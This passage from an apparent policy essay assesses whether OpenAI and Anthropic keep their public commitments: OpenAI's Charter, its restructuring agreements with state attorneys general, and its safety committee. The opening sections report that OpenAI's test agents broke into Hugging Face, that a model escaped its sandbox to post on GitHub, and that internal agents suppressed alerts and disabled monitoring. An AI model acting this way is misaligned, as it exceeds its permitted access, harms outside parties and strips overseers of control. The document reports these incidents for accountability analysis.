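| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, and evidence linking it to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

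The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI therefore took about a week to discover that its own models were the attackers.

### Accident or recklessness

The sensible version of a side constraint forbids both deliberate harm and taking certain risks. If it forbade every accident, it would forbid almost everything, because nearly any act carries some small risk to someone. Nozick saw this problem too.

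Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state criminal laws, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. A reckless developer has broken its pledge because it saw the danger and went ahead, while one that took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky has not. Negligence is harder to classify, but it should count against a company as specialized as OpenAI, especially when the activity is this risky.

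Some of the evidence suggests an accident. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI resumed testing only after repairing the ones it found. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know how important the message board was. The company told the public within a day of understanding what had happened.

The evidence of carelessness is stronger. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the ones available in July might have done worse.

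There had been other warnings. A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it had described pausing a different model that escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Only incidents from before July bear on what OpenAI should have expected.

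The decision to resume testing on July 7 looks most like a breach. Ten days earlier, responders had connected the agents' misbehavior to this same kind of test. OpenAI then fixed the damaged service and started again, still with impossible tasks and without the monitors. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable".

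But proof that the attack was foreseeable shows only negligence. To show recklessness, critics need evidence that someone did foresee it. The best evidence would be the responders' notes from June 27 and the record of who approved the restart. The restart was probably reckless if that person had read the notes, and negligent if nobody had passed them on. Wijk and colleagues can't settle this, because they investigated the agents' behavior and not OpenAI's handling of the earlier incidents.

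Negligence is hard to dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI itself writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Recklessness remains unproven. It is also doubtful that the damage amounted to harm to humanity, since the main victim was one company and it recovered. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which is fair because it mattered mostly for showing what could happen next.

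Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said California was singling the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That helps explain why the problem is difficult, but it isn't much of an excuse under this reading, because OpenAI's promise was about its own conduct.

### What OpenAI changed

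After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its test computers more tightly and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the June 27 responders would have had to justify letting the test run instead of needing a reason to stop it.

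These changes also make the next incident easier to judge. OpenAI can no longer say that it did not expect agents to cooperate or to attack outsiders. If it ran a similar test with the monitors off and agents broke into another company, that would be reckless by almost any definition. If the monitors were on and failed, the conclusion would be less clear. As Boone noted, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

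To know whether OpenAI follows its new rules, outsiders need to see what happens inside the company. In September, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November, with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the program did not meet the pledge, though later phases may. Critics could spot the shortfall within ten weeks because "employee-level access" is fairly specific, unlike "harm humanity".

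### Stopping to help a rival

OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival that gets close to AGI first is its most unusual limit, because the company could lose its business by keeping it. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The probability sounds precise but is hard to apply. Suppose forecasters give a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and give OpenAI a 70% chance. The rival has met the typical trigger, but because OpenAI is more likely to succeed, it could say that the rival is not close to getting there "before we do". It could also say that the rival is not safety-conscious enough. The Charter names nobody to decide these questions, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which has the most to lose if the pledge applies.

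OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra make it unclear whether the promise still applies. If the company has already built AGI, as its president believes, no rival can come close to building it first, and the promise has lapsed without OpenAI ever having to act on it. If Astra is not AGI, the promise still applies, and OpenAI should be able to say how it would recognize a qualifying rival. OpenAI can't reasonably treat AGI as having arrived when it announces a product, then treat it as still to come when the promise would require the company to step aside.

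OpenAI could have respectable reasons to hesitate before it stops competing with a rival and starts helping it. The drafters seem to have imagined one leading project, and if five companies are close to AGI, helping one of them does not end the race among the rest. An agreement between two large competitors to stop competing could also violate antitrust law. These are reasons to work out the terms early, perhaps with regulators, and they would be less convincing if OpenAI first raised them when a rival qualified.

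The change in OpenAI's language is some evidence that it no longer takes the commitment seriously. Euronews (2026) went further than the evidence when it reported that OpenAI would "no longer step aside", on the grounds that Altman's 2026 principles contain no such promise. The promise is still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, and Altman writes that OpenAI may at times need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. His wording is much vaguer than the promise, though, since a company can collaborate with a rival and still compete with it. Altman has promised to be open about such changes, so he could settle the matter by saying whether the commitment stands.

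The clearest evidence of refusal would be an internal finding that a rival met the conditions, followed by a decision to carry on as before. OpenAI's refusal to discuss an agreement with a qualifying rival that asked for one would also be strong evidence. Silence is weaker evidence, but it counts for more as AGI gets closer. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI regards the commitment and asked the company to describe its preparations in its first annual report on the mission. A company that meant to keep this promise would by now have some idea of who would judge whether a rival qualified, what help it would offer and what would happen to its customers.

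### Concentrating power

The word "unduly" implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, and any company that builds a very capable model gains some power by doing so. One way to draw the line is to call a concentration of power undue when it frees someone from checks that used to restrain them. Until now, a president who wanted to spy on every citizen would have needed thousands of officials, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. An AI system that did the spying alone would remove that check, while one that scheduled repairs for army trucks would not.

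By this standard, a military contract is not a breach in itself. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In early 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems, and said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. An assessment should examine whether the contract lets OpenAI detect and cut off uses that violate these limits, and whether the limits would survive a change in the law. If OpenAI learned that an agency was using its models for mass surveillance of citizens and kept supplying them, it would have broken its pledge. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a model's release, reviewed the contract.

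Lobbying is also a fair test, because OpenAI says that its principle of resisting concentrated power shapes how it engages in public policy. But OpenAI can't pass if critics count both support for regulation and opposition to it as a grab for power. It has done both, and each can be described that way. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and licenses can keep small competitors out. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and without such duties nobody outside the leading companies holds them accountable.

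A better test is whether a company asks for rules that would bind others but not itself, or tells officials in private something different from what it tells the public. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to loosen their planned rules for general-purpose AI while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI thought those rules were badly designed, but they would be evidence of a breach if it was privately trying to escape the kind of oversight it publicly requested.

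OpenAI CEO Sam Altman writes that a few companies could hold power over superintelligence, or that people could hold it "in a decentralized way", and he wants to give general AI to as many people as possible. The Decoder points out that he leaves out a third option, a variety of competing providers, and that by his logic OpenAI can remain a central provider while presenting itself as decentralizing power.

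The objection is a good one because access is different from control. If everyone in the world used ChatGPT and no other AI, they would all have access, but OpenAI would still decide which requests ChatGPT refused, what price to charge and whose accounts to close. Wide access might increase the company's power as more people came to depend on it. Evidence that power was spreading would include users moving easily to other providers and people outside the company being able to overrule it.

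OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change is evidence that a developer broke its pledge. For years, a clause said Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Willison, the clause appeared to end in April 2026. It would have kept AGI from one of the world's largest companies, so ending it could be seen as giving more power to the already powerful. But the clause would also have left OpenAI as the only company with the technology.

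A change in who can remove OpenAI's directors would be easier to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation can currently appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group. The company would remove an existing check if it took away that power when it sold shares to the public, or if it gave one person or investor votes that nobody could override. Removing such a check is most plausibly what "unduly" rules out.

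### Anthropic under the same standard

Anthropic's pledge has no equivalent of the Charter's list. But in a separate policy in 2023, the company promised to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

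That may be correct, but it is an argument for treating safety as a goal. A promise to pause alone matters only when rivals are not pausing. By giving it up for that reason, Anthropic showed that it had not treated the promise as a side constraint, or at least no longer did. Anthropic did this openly rather than secretly breaking its word, but it still repudiated a promise that people had relied on when they judged the company.

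In the same month, Anthropic kept a different limit. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A single verdict on whether Anthropic keeps its limits would obscure the fact that it abandoned one and kept another within weeks.

In November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The number of signatures shows how widely people hold this view, but the evidence for it is the February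 decision.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

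Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. If they are right, this is a serious objection to the delay as a way of making AI safer, but not under a side constraint, which concerns what Anthropic itself does even if rivals make up the difference.

However, the delay does not show that Anthropic has accepted a new constraint, because a company can wait once without committing to wait again. January will be a better test. If Anthropic starts training then with the security and alignment work unfinished, the delay was only a change of schedule. If it waits longer while its competitors pull ahead, it will be doing what it had promised to do until February.

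## What the attorneys general required when OpenAI restructured

OpenAI was less free to change its structure than Anthropic was to drop its promise to pause, because a charity controlled OpenAI and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court if the charity's directors betrayed its purpose. Each office spent more than a year examining OpenAI's plans, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object in return for written commitments. Nearly all of the commitments concern who makes decisions and what OpenAI discloses, and none specifies how anyone should benefit.

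### Why two state officials had a say

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity, so Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented roughly eight billion people, although she was elected in a state of about one million.

California's authority over OpenAI comes from the location of its assets. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that when a charity organizes and operates in California for charitable purposes, all its assets are dedicated to those purposes. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware but built up its assets in California, where it has its headquarters. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about the extent of California's authority, citing "productive cooperation" with both attorneys general's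 offices.

The two attorneys general had to decide whether the charity's directors were doing their duty, not whether AI benefits humanity. Not For Private Gain cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests. She also wanted the nonprofit to keep control and to be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. She hired an outside financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal.

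OpenAI's 2015 certificate described the charity's purpose as funding AI research that "will benefit the public", and said the organization would seek to release its technology as open source "when applicable". OpenAI later replaced this wording with its current mission. The petition argued that assets acquired under the old wording were still tied to it, so using them for the new mission was a violation. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had transferred assets to its for-profit arm in 2019 at fair market value, that its main asset was now its stake in that arm, and that nobody had diverted the stake to private use. If the petition is right about the law, a charity that rewrites its pledge may still have obligations under the earlier version.

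### From the 2024 plan to the agreements

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, the $6.6 billion that investors put into OpenAI in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit company without profit caps.

In December, OpenAI (2024) published a plan under which a new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The Markup (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI asking about the plan and the value of OpenAI's assets.

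Two coalitions with different demands objected in April 2025. More than 50 organizations supported one coalition's petition, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, determine the value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to independent charities. They cited a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators demanded that the full value of their assets go to independent foundations.

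Not For Private Gain's open letter asked the officials to keep the nonprofit in control. Its signers, who included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, argued that no price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes.

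The coalitions disagreed about how effective the nonprofit's control was. The nonprofit's board had fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The petition cited this as proof that the board could not control the company, whatever its legal powers. OpenAI attributed Altman's return to support from nearly all its employees and said it had since added independent directors. If the petition is right, a legal power to appoint directors guarantees little, and the assets are safer elsewhere.

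On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. Ten days later, its lawyers answered the petition, writing that the petitioners were now attacking a plan OpenAI was not pursuing. But they said OpenAI still needed a new structure to raise money. Google had committed $75 billion to AI and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, while many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind, a few companies without a charitable mission might control AGI.

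That argument assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI wins the race. Not For Private Gain had already replied that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the December plan would have removed. The reversal in May partly answered this objection, but it also weakened OpenAI's original case, because OpenAI completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still choosing the company's directors. A full separation was evidently not necessary.

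In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate gave them one. The attorneys general later required such a duty, but only for decisions about safety and security.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum between Bonta's office and OpenAI is dated October 27, 2025. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, with many of the same terms. The paragraph numbers below refer to the California memorandum.

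Under paragraph 3, OpenAI Group has the same mission as the nonprofit, and under paragraph 4 it must publish the Charter. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. But OpenAI Group can amend its mission if the nonprofit approves in writing, and no paragraph requires OpenAI to warn anyone before it rewrites the Charter. A heavily rewritten Charter would arguably not be the one it agreed to publish, though.

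Under paragraph 8, which matters most, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they deal with "safety and security issues". The rule covers everything the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, but the memorandum contains no other definition of a safety and security issue.

Suppose the board has to choose between spending $5 billion on computing power for safety research or on ChatGPT. If this counts as a safety issue, the directors may consider only the mission. If it counts as an ordinary budget question, they may weigh the mission against profit and could lawfully choose ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

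Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the memorandum cover the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit. A contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI therefore cannot fully defend a dangerous release by saying that the model passed its tests, because the committee could still have stopped it. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs the committee, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director. The memorandum does not bar other committee members from serving on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards.

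When OpenAI restructured, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paragraph 14 gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who served only on its board. Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit's power over the company's board would be practically meaningless if the people using it were loyal mainly to the company.

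That power comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26% stake. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, however, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

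The remaining main terms cover reporting and meetings. Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "progress toward its mission". Delaware law does not require PBCs to publish such a report. Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior members of the company to be available four times a year.

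Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission, a significant reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta cannot veto these changes, so he would have to go to court if OpenAI would not back down. But the notice does not count until it contains all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay for any experts he hires to review it.

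### Who can tell whether OpenAI complies

Most of the terms have one part that anyone can check and another that depends on private records or OpenAI's own judgment.

| Term | What anyone can check | What only the officials can check | What OpenAI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mission (3) | The wording of both certificates | Nothing more | What the mission requires |
| Charter (4) | Whether OpenAI publishes it | Nothing more | How to apply its principles |
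| Only the mission counts on safety (8) | Whether the company's certificate contains the rule | Directors' reasons, if the officials obtain the records | Which issues concern safety and security |
| SSC (9–11) | Who chairs it | The contract setting out its approval right | When to require safeguards or halt a release |
| Second nonprofit-only director (14) | Who serves on each board | Nothing more | Whom to choose |
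| Annual report (17) | Whether it appears | Whether it matches what OpenAI tells them privately | What counts as progress |
| Meetings (18) | Very little | Whether they happen and what OpenAI discloses | How candid to be |
| Notice of changes (19) | Some changes, after they happen | Whether the notice was early and complete | Whether to go ahead, unless a court intervenes |

The director requirement is the easiest to check because it has a number and a deadline. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledged that the Foundation met it by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. California's version leaves a little room for argument because it refers to "one current NFP director", which could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Jennings's version requires only that two directors stay off the company's board, so a new appointee clearly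 counts.

Other terms are harder to check than they seem. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it leaves that judgment to "the determination of the PBC Board". If a director also ran a company that bought heavily from OpenAI, a journalist could report the connection, but the board could still declare the director independent, and under the memorandum its decision would be final.

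The SSC's powers are even harder to assess. The memorandum refers to a September 15, 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI had still not published that document two years later, according to Not For Private Gain. An outsider who learned that OpenAI had released a model without the committee's approval could not be sure whether the release required it. Publishing the document and the contract would make violations much easier to recognize.

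The memorandum's largest gap is that it defines neither "benefit" nor "progress". Suppose OpenAI reports that ChatGPT gained 300 million users in a year and that AI cost two million people their jobs. OpenAI has made progress if the mission promises everyone access to AI, but has violated the mission if it promises that no one will be worse off, and the memorandum doesn't specify which reading is right. The requirement to "demonstrate" progress is also awkward, because an honest report might have to show that OpenAI had gone backward.

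In practice, therefore, the agreement mostly enforces the procedural reading of the pledge. A director who approved a risky release to please investors would violate paragraph 8 even if the release helped everyone, while a director who approved a release after considering only the mission might not, even if it killed thousands of people.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and his office relied on OpenAI's statements, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Proof that OpenAI had hidden a material fact in 2025 would give him grounds to challenge the restructuring, even if OpenAI had kept its promises about its future conduct and no one had been harmed.

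In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition called on Bonta to revisit the agreement, citing new evidence from a lawsuit. Ending the agreement requires both sides' written consent, but he reserved all his legal rights. The states can also act outside the agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026), and the California Attorney General sued under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

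### A rescue or a loss

People who judged the deal reached opposite conclusions partly because they compared it with different things. The comparison below follows Not For Private Gain's.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit controls the company | Yes, including its management | No | Through safety approvals and its power over directors |
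| Attorneys general can oversee the company | Yes | No | Through the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a safer rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, in the Charter |

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. In September 2026 it described the restructuring as "a major loss for the public". These judgments are compatible because the nonprofit ended up with much more power than the original proposal would have left it, but much less than it had before.

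The earlier structure is the fairer baseline for judging OpenAI, because its nonprofit already had those rights and a duty to protect them. The attorneys general did well measured against the December plan, which is the fairer baseline for them because they faced a company determined to restructure. If they had refused any deal, they might have had to sue and could have lost.

Jennings accurately said that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", but the pledge is also about who benefits. Suppose OpenAI builds a safe AGI and charges $10,000 a month for it, so that only rich people and large companies can afford it. The SSC would have no obvious reason to intervene, and the company's directors could weigh the mission against the profits. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have governed the AGI and had to put humanity first. It could have subsidized access or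 handed control to a public body. This is the most serious loss for anyone who thinks the pledge promises everyone a minimum or a fair share.

OpenAI defends the deal by comparing it with a future in which it cannot raise enough money. In *Our structure*, OpenAI also says the new arrangement ensures that its mission and commercial success "advance together". They often may, since more revenue can pay for more free access. But if they always did, paragraph 8 would be unnecessary, because it matters only when the mission and profit conflict.

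Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If so, the attorneys general preserved a form of control that the nonprofit was not using. The best evidence against this view would be cases in which the nonprofit overruled the company at substantial cost to its investors.

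### What California wanted for itself

The memorandum opens with nine recitals, clauses that explain the background to an agreement. Six describe how OpenAI and California benefit each other. They mention thousands of jobs, new office space, state and local taxes and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. The phrase "all of humanity" appears only once in the document, in a recital about how California's talent and ideas have helped OpenAI grow.

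Bonta was open about wanting OpenAI to stay in California. His statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), lists a commitment to remain in the state alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Other politicians also emphasized state or national interests. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Coons praised an arrangement that kept a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, stressed that OpenAI had always called Delaware its corporate home in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025).

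This is an ordinary conflict of interest. Bonta was supposed to protect a charity that exists for everyone, but he answers to Californian voters, who gain when a large employer stays. OpenAI could therefore offer to stay in California, which was valuable to him but had nothing to do with its mission. The memorandum contains no evidence that he accepted weaker safeguards in return. To show that he did, critics would need records of the negotiations, such as a draft with a stronger term that his office dropped after OpenAI threatened to leave.

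Bonta also had a good reason to keep OpenAI in California. His authority depends on its business and assets there, so he would have found it harder to supervise the company if it left. OpenAI's commitment to stay is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission, so the board could agree to a move abroad, after giving notice, if that would serve humanity better. But an annual report that counted jobs in San Francisco as progress toward benefiting all of humanity would be describing a local benefit that matters to California's voters.

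## If the pledge is about how decisions are made

The restructuring agreements are mostly about procedure, so they are easiest to judge under the procedural reading of the pledge. On that reading, a developer keeps its pledge if its important decisions meet three conditions:

- **People:** those with the authority to decide really do decide.
- **Reasons:** they decide for reasons that the pledge permits.
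- **Disclosure:** they tell the people they promised to tell.

A decision that fails any one of these is a breach.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

American courts already judge company directors largely by how they make decisions. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. The price was $55 a share, and the stock had been trading at about $38, so the shareholders did well. Delaware's Supreme Court still held, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), that the directors had breached their duty because they had not informed themselves before deciding.

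Disney's directors hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995, and he left 14 months later with severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued, but in 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the directors had breached no duty, although their procedure fell well short of best practice.

An AI developer could break its pledge by releasing a model that its safety committee never saw, even if the model turned out to be very beneficial. If the committee had examined the model carefully and honestly, the developer could have kept its pledge even if the model did great damage.

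That second case may seem too generous. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contrasts a criminal trial with a fair bet. A trial can follow every rule and still reach the wrong result by convicting an innocent person, but any outcome of a fair bet is fair because there is no separate standard for who should win. A developer's procedures are more like a trial, because gamblers agree to bet, whereas humanity never agreed to let the developer decide on its behalf. The procedures are worth having because they make bad results less likely, and a bad result is a reason to look at them again.

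### What to look for

Minutes and written reasons are the most direct evidence, but it matters when people wrote them. A memo written before a release that lists and answers the objections is harder to fake than minutes that lawyers edited afterward. If the minutes record a long discussion of safety, but the chief executive had texted a colleague that morning that the model must come out before a competitor's, the text is better evidence of why the company released it.

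A safety committee's vetoes show that it can say no. A lack of vetoes is ambiguous, because the committee may approve whatever it is given, or the engineers may fix problems before it meets. Checking whether the committee has staff helps to tell these apart, since without staff it can examine only what managers choose to bring it.

The timing of a rule change reveals the most about why a company made it. A company that loosens a safety rule two years before any model comes near it may simply have learned something, but one that loosens the rule in the week a model is about to break it probably did so to proceed with that model.

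### Twenty grades

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 terms of the restructuring agreements, using public evidence.

| Grade | Terms | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; same mission; published Charter; SSC's power to halt releases | Public records, and testimony that the SSC had delayed releases |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets; nonprofit's approval of major changes; SSC's status; its chair's position; meetings with officials; notice of changes; training | No public sign of a violation |
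| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | New protections, which lawsuits and experts call inadequate |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Only the mission counts on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the company's board | The Hugging Face attack; no visible oversight staff; directors' business ties |
| Uncertain (1) | Conflict-of-interest policy and three independent committees | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
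| To be determined (2) | Second nonprofit-only director; annual report | Deadlines had not passed |

The group did not find OpenAI plainly in violation of any term. But the largest category is "presumed", which means that outsiders had no evidence either way. Four of the five terms graded "compliant" concern things that stay true if nobody does anything, such as where the headquarters are. Only the grade for the SSC's power to halt releases rests on something people in the new structure chose to do.

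### What the safety committee has done

The evidence for that grade came from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In May 2026 the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the procedure affects decisions. He gave it under oath, and a committee that existed for show would probably not have asked for delays. But he did not explain when or why the committee asked for them, and it matters a great deal how much they cost OpenAI. Holding back a minor model for three days costs almost nothing, while holding back a flagship for three months could cost billions of dollars. The lack of pushback might mean that OpenAI respects the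 committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so delaying releases would not have prevented it. But the agreements also give the SSC oversight of how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked how the company contained its tests. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If it knew about them in June and honestly judged that testing could continue, the procedure worked but the committee judged poorly. If managers withheld the warnings, the people responsible for safety never had the chance to decide. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack. When TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents, OpenAI did not reply.

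The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff helps them. If five members each gave ten hours a week, they would spend 50 hours a week overseeing one of the largest AI developers, little more than one full-time employee would. In September the nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop a release.

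According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, the last just before the attack. Closing a team is weak evidence by itself, because its members may do the same work elsewhere in the company. A count of the people working on safety before and after each change would be more useful.

### Rules that changed, and rules that didn't

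OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The company promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the document was 17 months old and did not reflect the restructuring. It also contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. OpenAI had intended to write those before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra as critical in hacking without having done so. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was improvising. In OpenAI's favor, it paused some training and testing in August and announced that it would update the framework.

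In May OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. This policy is narrower and mostly covers models released to outsiders. The older framework also covers models used only inside the company, and it requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for violating the newer policy, but there is no such penalty for violating the older one, so its stricter promises are easier to drop.

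A watchdog group has also claimed that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be simple to settle by checking whether the assessments are public. OpenAI disputed the group's earlier claim that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated California's AI safety law.

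### Who sits on the boards

In September the OpenAI Foundation's board grew to 11 directors when Paul Christiano joined. Nine of them also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered overruling the company, those nine would be reviewing their own decision, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not outvote them. The overlap matters less on the SSC, where both Kolter and Christiano sit.

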